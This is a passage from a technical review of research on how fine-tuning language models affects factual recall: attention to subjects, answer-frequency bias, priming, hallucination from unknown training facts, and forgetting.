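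Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, derived a similar rule from their own one-layer model. During training, a token gets less attention the more evenly it is associated with different answers. In actual one-layer models, the correlation between attention and this diversity of answers was stronger than −0.8. They also repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's comparison of single and varied biographies on two multi-layer models, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, and found the same pattern. In their theory, variety makes the template words less informative, so the model relies more on the name. The pattern supports the theory only modestly, because Allen-Zhu and Li had already explained it without the theory.

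Changing attention directly is a better test. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about some invented people through additional pretraining, then fine-tuned it on questions. As they replaced more of the questions with ones about people the model had never read about, attention to the names in test questions fell, and so did accuracy. They then added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to its value before fine-tuning. With the penalty, the model made far fewer errors on both the affected type of question and a set of real-world questions.

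Dang and colleagues conclude that changes in attention are a key contributor to the errors, but part of their evidence conflicts with this. On the real-world questions, accuracy improved with the penalty even though attention to the names dropped further than without it. The penalty must have helped there by preserving something other than the amount of attention to the names, such as the information that attention passes on.

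Their results more clearly support the other half of the account, that familiar examples normally strengthen attention to the subject. When the model trained only on familiar people, the same penalty lowered both its attention to names and its accuracy. Adding familiar examples at the end of training on unfamiliar ones restored both, and worked better than mixing the same examples in at random. Ghosal and colleagues had suggested the opposite order, with popular facts first and obscure ones afterwards.

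Kaplan and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against attention as the main cause. They trained different parts of Qwen2.5-1.5B on their mixture of known and unknown facts, then tested the model on other facts it knew before fine-tuning.

| Weights trained | Training facts | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | Known and unknown | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | Known and unknown | 78.2% |
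| All | Known and unknown | 78.0% |
| All | Known only | 95.8% |

Almost all of the damage appeared when the attention weights stayed fixed, not when only those weights were trained. This suggests that changes to the attention weights did not cause most of it. Attention itself could still have shifted while its weights were fixed, because each layer computes it from vectors that earlier feed-forward parts have changed.

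The two sets of experiments also tested different things. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on facts it hadn't already learned and tested it on facts it had learned very well. The one-layer model predicts that such well-learned facts are the hardest to hide by shifting attention, and fine-tuning on either half of PopQA-Controlled gave similar results on the most popular questions. So a loss of attention may well make weakly learned facts harder to extract, while training on unknown facts may do a different kind of damage, through the feed-forward layers, that affects even the best-learned facts.

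The transplant method that Zucchet and colleagues used in pretraining could help test whether attention explains the 7-point gap. A researcher could give the model trained on the obscure half of PopQA-Controlled the attention patterns of the model trained on the popular half. The gap should mostly disappear if attention explains it.

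## How the answers in the fine-tuning data bias later answers

Both halves of PopQA-Controlled had the same three training answers, so they differed only in how popular their subjects were. But the choice of answers matters too. If the fine-tuning examples name a city much more or less often than the pretrained model would predict, the fine-tuned model's answers about other people can shift towards or away from that city.

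Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran (2023) named this effect "frequency shock" in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models*. In their example, a pretrained model correctly completes "Marat Makhmutov was born in" with "Moscow", but completes it with "Baku" after fine-tuning on data in which each city is the answer to five birthplace questions. That is a surprisingly high share for Baku, which is the answer only 4 times in LAMA, a set of facts taken from the Wikidata database, compared with 13 times for Moscow.

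In a frequency shock, the model gives rare answers too often if they appeared in the fine-tuning data, and doesn't give common answers often enough if the data underrepresents them. In the extreme case, which Kazemi and colleagues call "range shift", the model answers almost only with names that were answers in the fine-tuning data.

### How a shift in preference flips an answer

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's choice depends on what it knows about the person and on a general preference for each city, and fine-tuning changes only the preference. If LAMA reflects what the model expects, it starts out favouring Moscow over Baku by 13 to 4, or 3.25 to 1. The fine-tuning data has a ratio of 1 to 1. If the model adjusts fully, the odds change by the same factor for everyone:

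new odds = old odds × (ratio in fine-tuning ÷ expected ratio) = old odds ÷ 3.25

The starting odds below are invented, and the calculation ignores all other cities.

| Right answer | Odds of Moscow over Baku before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow | 10 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 | Stays right |
| Moscow | 2 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 | Becomes wrong |
| Baku | 2 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 | Becomes right |
| Baku | 0.5 to 1 | 0.15 to 1 | Stays right |

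The model still has the same information about each person, but its answer changes from Moscow to Baku wherever the odds only slightly favored Moscow. These changes correct some answers about people from Baku and introduce errors about people from Moscow. If the test contains 13 people from Moscow for every 4 from Baku, and the odds of Moscow over Baku are between 1 and 3.25 for 30% of each group, the model loses about four right answers and gains about one for every 17 people tested.

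### Matched and mismatched answers

Kazemi and colleagues tested this with the 11-billion-weight version of T5, the model that Roberts and colleagues had used for closed-book questions. They built three datasets covering 41 relations. Each dataset had 30,000 training questions, but they differed in how closely the frequencies of the training answers matched those of the test answers.

- **Low mismatch.** Both sets of questions came from natural samples of Wikidata.
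- **Medium mismatch.** The test questions were the same, but every training answer to a given relation appeared equally often.
- **High mismatch.** No test answer appeared as a training answer.

The table shows how often the model's top answer was right, averaged over the relations.

| Mismatch | Correlation of answer frequencies | No fine-tuning | Worked examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
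| Low | 0.68 | 35.2% | 47.0% | 51.9% |
| Medium | 0.30 | 35.2% | 42.8% | 43.6% |
| High | −0.02 | 19.5% | 27.0% | 18.0% |

Fine-tuning helped a lot when the frequencies matched and hurt slightly when the answers didn't overlap. Missing answers can't explain the drop from low to medium mismatch, because the medium-mismatch training set covered 96% of the test answers, while the low-mismatch set covered 84%. A version of T5 with 60 million weights showed the same pattern, and high mismatch cut its score from 12.6% to 5.9%.

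Kazemi and colleagues measured the bias directly by counting how often the model named ten common places, such as London and Paris, and ten rare ones, such as Boise and Tirana. After fine-tuning on the medium-mismatch data, it named the common places almost a third less often and the rare ones about six times as often. When it named a common place, it was right 68.5% of the time, up from 41.2%. When it named a rare one, its accuracy fell from 47.9% to 14.4%. This fits the calculation above, in which the model still says "Moscow" only when it has strong evidence for it.

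The damage could be severe for individual relations. On the high-mismatch data, the number of correct birthplaces fell from 63 to 5 out of 1,068. Sixty right answers became wrong, and 59 of the new answers came from the training data.

It is harder to say how much of the drop from low to medium mismatch comes from answer frequencies, because the two training sets also contain different facts, and the evenly balanced one may include more obscure people. High mismatch doesn't always make fine-tuning harmful. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on PopQA-Controlled, whose training data also contained no test answers. The T5 result may look worse partly because Kazemi and colleagues chose the training epoch using validation questions with answers from the same pool as the training answers, which favours a model biased towards those answers.

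All three training sets were the same size, so these experiments don't show how the bias depends on the number of examples. *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning* reports that fine-tuning changes a model's topic and style preferences quickly but teaches it facts slowly. If preferences for particular answers also change quickly, a small dataset could be enough to create a bias.

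### Restoring the original preferences

Kazemi and colleagues tried two remedies. Model mixing averages the fine-tuned model's score for each answer with the score from the original model, with or without worked examples in the prompt. Mixture training adds ordinary pretraining text to the fine-tuning data, so that names appear about as often as they did in pretraining.

In the calculation above, averaging the probabilities from before and after fine-tuning would restore the correct answer for the person from Moscow whose odds started at 2 to 1. The probability of Moscow was 67% before fine-tuning and 38% afterwards, so the average is about 52%. But averaging would also undo the improvement for the person from Baku.

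| Method | Low mismatch | Medium mismatch | High mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 51.9% | 43.6% | 18.0% |
| Model mixing (with worked examples) | 53.5% | 46.9% | 26.2% |
| Mixture training (15 pretraining examples per question) | 52.7% | 45.6% | 19.5% |
| Both | 53.4% | 47.2% | 26.7% |

Model mixing accounts for most of the improvement, but it requires running two models for every question. With high mismatch, the combination did no better than the original model prompted with worked examples, which scored 27.0%. This prompted model also beat ordinary fine-tuning on average across the three datasets, by 38.9% to 37.8%.

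Adjusting the output scores has also worked for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of classes. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024) reports that classifiers fine-tuned on only some of their classes seem to lose the ability to recognise the others. After the scores were adjusted, they often recognised those other classes better than they had before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had shifted the scores towards some classes without destroying the ability to recognise the rest.

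### When ten new facts change thousands of answers

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) found a stronger bias while testing how many facts LoRA can add, in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*. They used the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and 21,036 questions generated from DBpedia. They taught the model between 1 and 3,000 facts it didn't know, sometimes adding paraphrases or known facts, and then asked all the questions again with ten prompts for each.

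The model learned almost all the new facts in every case but one. It learned 98% of a set of 3,000 new facts, but only 48% in the same number of passes through the data when the training also included ten known facts for each new one. Its other answers often got worse. After it learned ten new facts, its reliability improved on 2% of the questions and declined on 24.5%. Its score on MMLU fell from 67.7% to 61.5%.

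In that case the number of different answers fell by more than half, from 48,136 to 22,804. The model answered "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times out of about 210,000. Pletenev and colleagues call such answers "exploded" and conclude that models fall back on a few over-represented answers when the training data is biased towards certain entities.

Their results don't quite establish that cause. They never varied how often each answer appeared in training, and the number of different answers largely recovered with 50 or more new facts. After learning ten new facts, the model lost 409 well-known ones. Exploded answers replaced 29% of these, but training answers replaced only 4%. Most of the exploded answers therefore weren't training answers, so frequency shock in its simple form can't explain them. With 500 new facts and one known fact for each, the pattern was closer to frequency shock.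 Exploded answers replaced only 1% of the lost facts, while training answers replaced 23%.

The training also almost eliminated refusals. Before training, the model declined to answer 3,189 questions (15%), with phrases such as "I couldn't find any information". Training on one new fact reduced refusals to 758, and training on one new fact with ten known ones reduced them to zero. New facts alone can't explain the drop, since adding known facts reduced refusals further. Every training example gave a direct answer, so the model probably learned to always give one.

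A developer may be able to use this tendency to make a model say "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses attached to unfamiliar training examples. If those responses are "I don't know", the model can learn to give the same answer to other unfamiliar questions.

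### New words in unrelated contexts

A single text can have a similar effect. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a strange passage that associated joy with the colour vermilion. The model was then more likely to give "vermilion" as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this effect "priming".

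They wrote 1,320 texts with Gemini, ranging from true facts to scrambled words. Each ended in one of 12 keywords, which were colours, places, jobs or foods. They trained a model on one text at a time, placing it among the other examples in 20 to 40 consecutive updates. Then they gave the model unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and measured:

priming = average of (probability of the keyword after training ÷ probability before)

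The score is a ratio, so a keyword can have a high score and still be unlikely. A score of 100 could mean that its probability rose from one in a million to one in 10,000. Sun and colleagues therefore also generated text from the model and confirmed that the keywords appeared more often.

The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword in its original text before training. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and very little when it was higher. The relationship held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and in PaLM 2 it appeared after only three presentations of a text, spaced 20 updates apart. Priming depended on how surprising the word was in its context, so even a common word such as "spaghetti" could cause it if the text used the word oddly. Priming was much weaker when the prompt concerned another theme, such as jobs instead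 of colours.

Sun and colleagues don't know why surprise has this effect. Learning a surprising word might require a larger change to the weights, which could then affect more prompts. In the first few updates, memorisation and priming did rise together in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma.

They tested two ways to reduce priming:

- **Stepping stones.** A rewritten text leads up to the surprising word. For a text claiming that ripe bananas are vermilion, the new version first calls them "a bright red-orange color", which makes "vermilion" less surprising. This lowered priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama.
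- **Ignoring the largest changes.** After training, the researchers undid the 8% of weight changes that were largest and kept the rest. Priming in PaLM 2 fell by a median of 96%.

In both cases, the model still learned the original text. The stepping-stone result supports the idea that surprise causes priming, because the rewritten text makes the same claim in a less surprising way. However, Sun and colleagues applied this method only to the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, some of which would probably have caused less on a second run anyway. Simply rewording and rearranging the texts reduced priming less than stepping stones did, which suggests that the lower surprise matters.

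### Telling answer bias from loss of attention

Answer bias and loss of attention to the subject can both lead the model to give a plausible answer that is correct for someone else. Loss of attention reduces the influence of the person's name, whereas answer bias could leave attention unchanged but make the question itself favor an answer such as "Baku" more strongly.

There is some evidence for each effect separately. Answer frequencies can't explain the gap between the two halves of PopQA-Controlled, because both halves had the same training answers. A loss of attention can't easily explain why T5 named rare places six times as often, because a model that ignores the person should give common answers. Dang and colleagues reduced errors by limiting changes in the attention layers' output, but they did not vary answer frequency.

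Many errors may depend partly on the subject of the question, not only on which answers were common in training. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) taught models arbitrary labels for groups of subjects, such as "crab" for places in Europe. The models' wrong answers about other subjects matched the most common training label more often than chance. But a probe that read the subject's vector from before fine-tuning predicted the errors better than that label did.

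One way to measure general bias is to separate the part of an answer's score that is the same for every question. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode*, do this by averaging the model's final vectors over many questions. The average gives each answer a baseline score, and the rest of the score depends on the question. They studied models without further fine-tuning and found that removing the component linked to word frequency rarely recovered the right answer. Comparing the baselines before and after fine-tuning would show how much it had changed the model's general preferences.

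A controlled experiment could separate the two effects by using invented people, as Allen-Zhu and Li did. All the facts would appear in pretraining, some often and some rarely. Researchers would then fine-tune four copies of the model:

| | Answers as frequent as in pretraining | Rare answers over-represented |
|---|---|---|
| **Often-mentioned people** | Neither effect expected | Answer bias |
| **Rarely mentioned people** | Loss of attention | Both |

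Answer bias should push errors towards the over-represented cities even when the training examples are about often-mentioned people. Loss of attention should lower accuracy even when the answer frequencies match. The researchers could then give each model the attention patterns of the copy in which neither effect is expected. This should repair errors caused by lost attention but leave most of the answer bias. Correcting the baseline scores would separate the two effects less clearly, because it could repair both kinds of error. Once a generic answer loses its advantage, even weak support from the person's name may be enough for the model to answer correctly.

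## What happens when fine-tuning examples contain unknown facts

People who write fine-tuning data seldom know which facts a model has stored, so some of their answers will be new to it. In an April 2023 lecture, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that such answers teach a model to make things up, even when they are correct. In one example reported by the news site The Decoder, training a model to answer "Sci-Fi" for the genre of *Star Wars* teaches it to state a fact it holds, provided it has already stored the genre. In another, the model has never stored the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, so training it to answer "Solo" teaches it to name a film when it has no title stored. Leo Gao made a related point in 2021 in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, which says that a model that imitates people can go wrong because they may have knowledge it lacks.

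If a model uses this habit only on questions it has no answer to, it can still recall the facts it holds. It would be more worrying if the habit spread to questions the model could answer before fine-tuning.

### Sorting facts by repeated sampling

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning on new facts leads to more hallucination in PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. To find out which facts the model already held, they took questions on 12 relations from EntityQuestions and wrote ten prompts for each question, each containing four randomly chosen worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded the model's greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at every step, and 16 randomly sampled answers. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the facts into four categories.

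| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All right | Any result | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Some right | Any result | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | None right | At least one right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
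| Unknown | None right | None right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The Unknown label seems mostly accurate, because after fine-tuning on other facts, the model never answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. Gekhman and colleagues also considered using invented facts, which would certainly be new, but a false answer about a real person can contradict something the model has stored. For example, training it to say that Barack Obama was born in London would change a fact rather than add one.

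### Varying the share of unknown facts

Every training set contained 6,142 questions with the same mix of relations, but the share of Unknown facts differed. The researchers updated all of the model's weights for 50 passes through the data, by which point the model answered every training question correctly. No subject or answer from the training questions appeared in the test, so a lower test score mostly meant the model was failing on facts it had held before.

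Accuracy fell as the share of Unknown facts rose, by up to 14 percentage points. Since the training sets were all the same size, this could have happened simply because more Unknown facts left room for fewer known ones. To check, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown facts and trained on whatever remained. The result depended on how long they trained:

- **At the best stopping point**, after 5 to 10 passes, deleting the Unknown facts made almost no difference. They were useless but harmless.
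- **After 50 passes**, the model trained with Unknown facts did much worse than the one trained without them. Fifty passes over known facts alone did little damage.

The difference arose because the model learned Unknown facts far more slowly than Known ones. At the best stopping point, it had learned most of the Known training facts but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. With equal numbers of each, test accuracy was 43.0% at that point and 38.8% after 50 passes through the training data.

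Early stopping preserved those four points largely by keeping the model from learning the new facts. It therefore suits a developer who only wants to extract stored facts, but not one who is trying to teach new ones.

Gekhman and colleagues then fitted a formula to the accuracy after every pass, across all the mixtures:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ all training facts) − 8.3 × (Unknown facts learned ÷ all training facts)

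"Known" here covers the three categories other than Unknown. In the half-and-half training set, going from learning none of the Unknown facts to learning all of them should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, which is almost exactly the measured drop. The formula is less good at predicting the level of accuracy, giving 40.6% before the drop, which is more than two points too low. Overall, it accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

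Learning the Unknown facts is a much more likely cause of the loss than other kinds of overfitting, because the models trained only on known facts had the same 50 passes and lost little. A good fit alone doesn't prove this, since each additional pass also gives the model more time to overfit in other ways.

The model also got worse on seven relations that were absent from the training data. For example, training on Unknown facts about where places are located could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. The effect was smaller on these relations, with a loss of up to 6 points and coefficients of 3.2 and −3.0.

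### Why partly known facts worked best

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the best-known facts make the best training data by training on one category of facts at a time. The table shows accuracy on the test questions, where "best" means the best stopping point in training.

| Training facts | All questions, best | HighlyKnown, best | MaybeKnown, best | All questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown, 50 passes |
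|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 98.7% | 60.1% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 98.4% | 69.9% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 95.0% | 59.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 95.6% | 52.9% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 98.0% | 67.6% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the model answered every HighlyKnown question correctly with all ten prompts. After 50 passes over Unknown facts, it got 44% of those questions wrong (bottom right of the table).

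Training on MaybeKnown facts gave the best overall result, about 3 points higher than training on HighlyKnown facts. Roughly 2.5 of those points came from MaybeKnown questions, which make up about a quarter of the test. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that a model needs to train on MaybeKnown facts to handle such facts in the test. A few may be enough, since the natural mix did just as well when training stopped at the best point.

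They did not test why. One plausible reason is that a model learns little from an answer it would have given anyway. In Ghosal and colleagues' one-layer model, the push towards the subject shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the right answer, so a HighlyKnown fact may give almost no push. A MaybeKnown fact leaves room for improvement, and its subject still supports the right answer well enough for the push to go in the right direction.

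This is largely consistent with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that well-known facts make better training data. The popular half of their data probably contained both HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown facts, and the obscure half probably held most of the Unknown ones. In both studies, the facts the model knew least well made the worst training data. Gekhman and colleagues add that, among facts the model already knows, the best-known aren't necessarily the most useful for training.

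The benefit of training on half-known facts appears only when the test includes half-known facts. Kaplan and colleagues used the same four categories but kept only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts, and they tested the model on other HighlyKnown facts. In the table above, training on HighlyKnown facts and training on MaybeKnown facts gave nearly identical results on such questions (98.7% and 98.4%).

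### What a model answers when it does not know

A drop in accuracy on known facts doesn't show what the model has learned to do with questions it can't answer, which is what Schulman's conjecture is about. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* addresses that directly. In this account, a model that can't work out the answers to unfamiliar training questions can still lower its training loss by learning what those answers tend to look like. The best it can do is a "blind guess", a single distribution of answers that fits all the unfamiliar examples as well as possible without using the question:

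P_unf = the distribution P that minimises the total loss over the unfamiliar examples

The model then falls back on the same guess when it meets an unfamiliar question later.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama-2-7B on MMLU, where every answer is A, B, C or D. In the first training set, the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second training set, familiar questions still had an even spread, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers drifted towards an even spread and the second model's towards B and C.

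They found the same pattern on TriviaQA with three training sets.

| Answers in the training data | Behaviour on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions | More and more "I don't know" |
| As many "I don't know" answers, regardless of familiarity | A mixture that did not depend on familiarity |

The most important comparison is in the last row. Both models were trained on "I don't know" equally often, but only the one trained to give that answer to unfamiliar questions learned when to use it. Kang and colleagues changed nothing else, so this is strong evidence that the answers in unfamiliar fine-tuning examples control how a model answers questions it finds unfamiliar.

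Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. The model earned 2 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. It guessed when "I don't know" also lost 3 points, but increasingly declined to answer unfamiliar questions when "I don't know" scored zero. A guess with probability p of being right scores 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 points on average, so declining for zero points is better when p is below 60%.

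These experiments support Schulman's conjecture for unfamiliar questions. They don't explain why a model starts to fail on questions it could answer before, unless it also starts giving the blind guess on those. The next section covers other explanations and ways to prevent these failures.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to all the Unknown facts in their half-and-half training set with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and that accuracy did not decline with longer training. It gave wrong answers to about 22% of all the test questions, down from 57%. But it also gave fewer right answers, about 36% instead of 43%, so it had learned to decline some questions it would otherwise have got right.

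### Known, unknown and false answers in LLaMA-7B

Gekhman and colleagues worked with only one model, partly because sorting the facts took more than 15 million answers. In *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran a simpler comparison on LLaMA-7B. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on 2,500 questions it had answered correctly, another on 2,500 it had answered wrongly, and a third on a mixture.

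In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions with either true or false answers. They made the false answers by shuffling the true ones within each relation, so "Royal Navy" might become "United States Marine Corps" in a question about where someone served. The table gives scores on 2,000 other questions, both by exact match and by a looser rule that accepts any output containing the right answer.

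| Fine-tuning data | Exact match | Right answer anywhere in the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 35.2% |
| Known facts | 33.0% | 33.9% |
| Mixed facts | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| Unknown facts | 27.6% | 28.8% |
| 5,000 questions, true answers | 28.8% | 29.9% |
| 5,000 questions, false answers | 10.8% | 12.5% |

As in PaLM 2, training on known facts gave the best scores and training on unknown facts the worst. Fine-tuning seems to have extracted very little, though. Training on known facts more than doubled the exact-match score, but the original model scored higher than every fine-tuned copy under the looser rule, so most of the apparent gain came from shorter answers. The looser rule favours the original model somewhat, because a long output has more chances to mention the right answer. With ten worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the model scored 35.1% by exact match, also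 above all the fine-tuned copies.

False answers did far more damage, relative to their own comparison group, than unknown facts did. This makes sense if much of the harm comes from contradicting what the model has stored. A model with no stored answer to a question can't distinguish a true answer from a false one of the right type.

Yuan and colleagues found some support for this in larger models, using worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. LLaMA-65B scored 52.5% when given ten examples with true answers. Shuffling the answers lowered its score to 26.6% when the model knew the facts in the examples, but only to 42.9% when it didn't. However, shuffled examples had hardly any effect on LLaMA-7B, so the prompt experiments can't directly explain what happened when that model was fine-tuned.

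The harm from unknown facts extends beyond short answers. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists controlled studies that found more false statements after training on unknown facts, both in long-form text and in instruction data where researchers sorted the individual claims.

### Facts with traces of prior knowledge

Most of these comparisons treat the training facts as groups, but Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) followed individual facts in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the codes that two biomedical catalogues assign to their terms. For example, the Human Phenotype Ontology gives "ataxia" the code HP:0001251. These codes are almost impossible to guess, so they make a cleaner test than birthplaces or occupations.

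Before training, the researchers sampled 50 answers from the model for each term. They counted the model as having "latent knowledge" of a code if at least one answer was right. They then trained it with LoRA on 800 terms from this catalogue, using five wordings of each question, and tested it after each of 20 passes. The share of codes it got right rose from 2.8% to 71.9%.

They measured the speed of learning with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. Here it measures how long the model takes to first give the right code. The hazard is the rate at which the model is learning the facts it hasn't yet learned at a given moment, and a hazard ratio compares this rate between two groups.

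Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi estimated a hazard ratio of 2.6 for latent knowledge (2.7 in their table of results), after adjusting for how often the terms and codes appear in the medical literature and in disease annotations. Suppose the model has latent knowledge of 100 unlearned facts and no latent knowledge of 100 equally common ones. If it learns 10 facts from the second group in the next pass, it should learn about 26 from the first. The true ratio changed during training, so 2.6 is an average over the 20 passes.

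The unadjusted gap was larger, with the model taking 2.9 passes on average to learn codes with latent knowledge and 11.4 to learn the rest. By the end, it had learned 98.4% of the codes with latent knowledge and 69.7% of those without. The model also learned faster when it had more knowledge. Facts it got right in at least 10% of samples took one pass on average, compared with 3.4 for those it got right less often.

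They tested generalization on another catalogue, the Gene Ontology, by training the model on 400 terms and holding out another 400. The model originally got 379 of the held-out codes wrong. It got only 22 of these (5.8%) right after at least one of the 20 passes, and nearly all 22 were among the 40 or so codes it had latent knowledge of. The 5.8% may overstate the lasting gain, because one right answer was enough to count. A model can't work out one code from another, so these few successes look like extraction of facts it already partly knew.

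Losses were more common than gains. Of 43 codes that the model had right before training, 24 became wrong at least once. Codes in the training data had a much lower risk of this (hazard ratio 0.10). Latent knowledge gave no clear protection, but with only 43 codes, this is weak evidence.

### Where known ends and unknown begins

The studies draw the line between known and unknown in quite different places.

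| Study | What counts as known or familiar | What the test counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and colleagues | Subject in the more popular half | Other questions, whether or not the model held the answers |
| Gekhman and colleagues | At least 1 of 170 answers right | Held-out questions from all four categories |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Consistently right across prompts | Held-out facts that were also consistently right |
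| Kang and colleagues (TriviaQA) | At least 6 of 12 samples right | Held-out questions, grouped by familiarity |
| Yuan and colleagues | Model answers the question correctly | 2,000 questions about popular and obscure subjects |
| Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi | At least 1 of 50 samples right (latent knowledge) | Trained and held-out codes |

If a model gets a fact right in a third of its samples, Kang and colleagues would class the fact as unfamiliar, but Gekhman and colleagues would class it as known. On MMLU, Kang and colleagues use an even stricter cutoff, classing a question as unfamiliar unless the model gives the right letter a probability of about 70% or more. A finding about "unknown facts" in one study may therefore concern facts that would count as known in another.

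Sampling can also make a fact look known when it isn't. Suppose a model has learned nothing about the journalist Scott McGrew but answers "journalist" 2% of the time when asked for the job of any unfamiliar person. The chance that it gives that answer at least once in 160 independent samples is 1 − 0.98¹⁶⁰, or about 96%, so the fact would probably be classified as WeaklyKnown. This may be one reason the models fine-tuned by Gekhman and colleagues never got more than about 17% of the WeaklyKnown test questions right.

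A fact can also be labeled Unknown when the model already holds it. When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer than ten prompts to sort the facts, the fine-tuned model answered more of the supposedly Unknown questions correctly. Even many failed attempts don't prove that a fact is missing, since the probe in *Inside-Out* sometimes ranked the right answer first after the model had given 1,000 wrong ones.

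The results show little sign of a natural boundary between known and unknown facts. After 50 passes, WeaklyKnown facts did more damage than MaybeKnown ones and less than Unknown ones, and biomedical codes were easier to learn the more often the model's samples had been right before training. The lack of a clear boundary also blurs the difference between teaching and extraction. If a model gave the right code in 2 samples out of 50 before fine-tuning and gives it every time afterwards, fine-tuning has strengthened a link that pretraining had begun. Plotting the outcome for each fact against its share of right samples before fine-tuning would show how much depends on that earlier link, without deciding in advance which facts the model knew.

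## Why learning new facts makes a model lose old ones

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a PaLM 2 model on facts that were new to it. After 50 passes over those facts, the model gave wrong answers to 44% of the questions it had answered reliably before. Such losses have three main explanations, which make different predictions.

| Explanation | What fine-tuning does | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Teaches the model to give a plausible answer without using what it has stored | Damage depends on the kind of question and can begin before the model has learned the new facts |
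| Overwriting | Changes the weights that held old facts so that they hold new ones | Damage grows as the model learns, and an old fact fails however someone asks for it |
| Lost access | Leaves old facts in place but disturbs their retrieval | Another wording, a better prompt or a little unrelated training brings the facts back |

Overwriting could happen because the model's memory is full, so that any new fact could displace any old one. It could also happen because similar facts interfere with each other. In that case, new facts about cities should damage old facts about cities more than old facts about songs. Guessing and lost access can both explain the forgetting, since a model that guesses isn't retrieving what it has stored.

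### Damage that grows with learning

Kaplan and colleagues used data that makes it possible to measure three things separately instead of combining them in a single test score. Accuracy on known training facts shows whether the model has learned the task, accuracy on unknown training facts shows whether it has learned anything new, and accuracy on known facts left out of training shows what it has lost.

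In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on the left-out facts fell by about 15 points from its early peak of 93% as the model learned the unknown facts. The decline levelled off once the model had learned them, and it did not occur when the training data contained only known facts. Accuracy fell further on facts the model had known less firmly, from about 64% to 43%.

This timing also changes how to read an earlier result from the same experiments, in which training only the attention weights did little harm. That model learned just 1% of the unknown facts, so it may have kept its old facts simply because it learned almost no new ones. Training different parts of the feed-forward layers gave results in between:

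| Weights trained | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on left-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward, output matrices only | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Feed-forward, input matrices only | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| All feed-forward weights | 94.1% | 78.2% |

The more new facts a model learned, the more old ones it lost. This pattern fits better with new facts overwriting old ones than with the model starting to guess, but it doesn't show whether the lost facts are erased or still stored but can't be retrieved.

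### New names that resemble old ones

To test whether similarity matters, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question and the range of countries were the same for both groups, and the model learned all the new facts in both.

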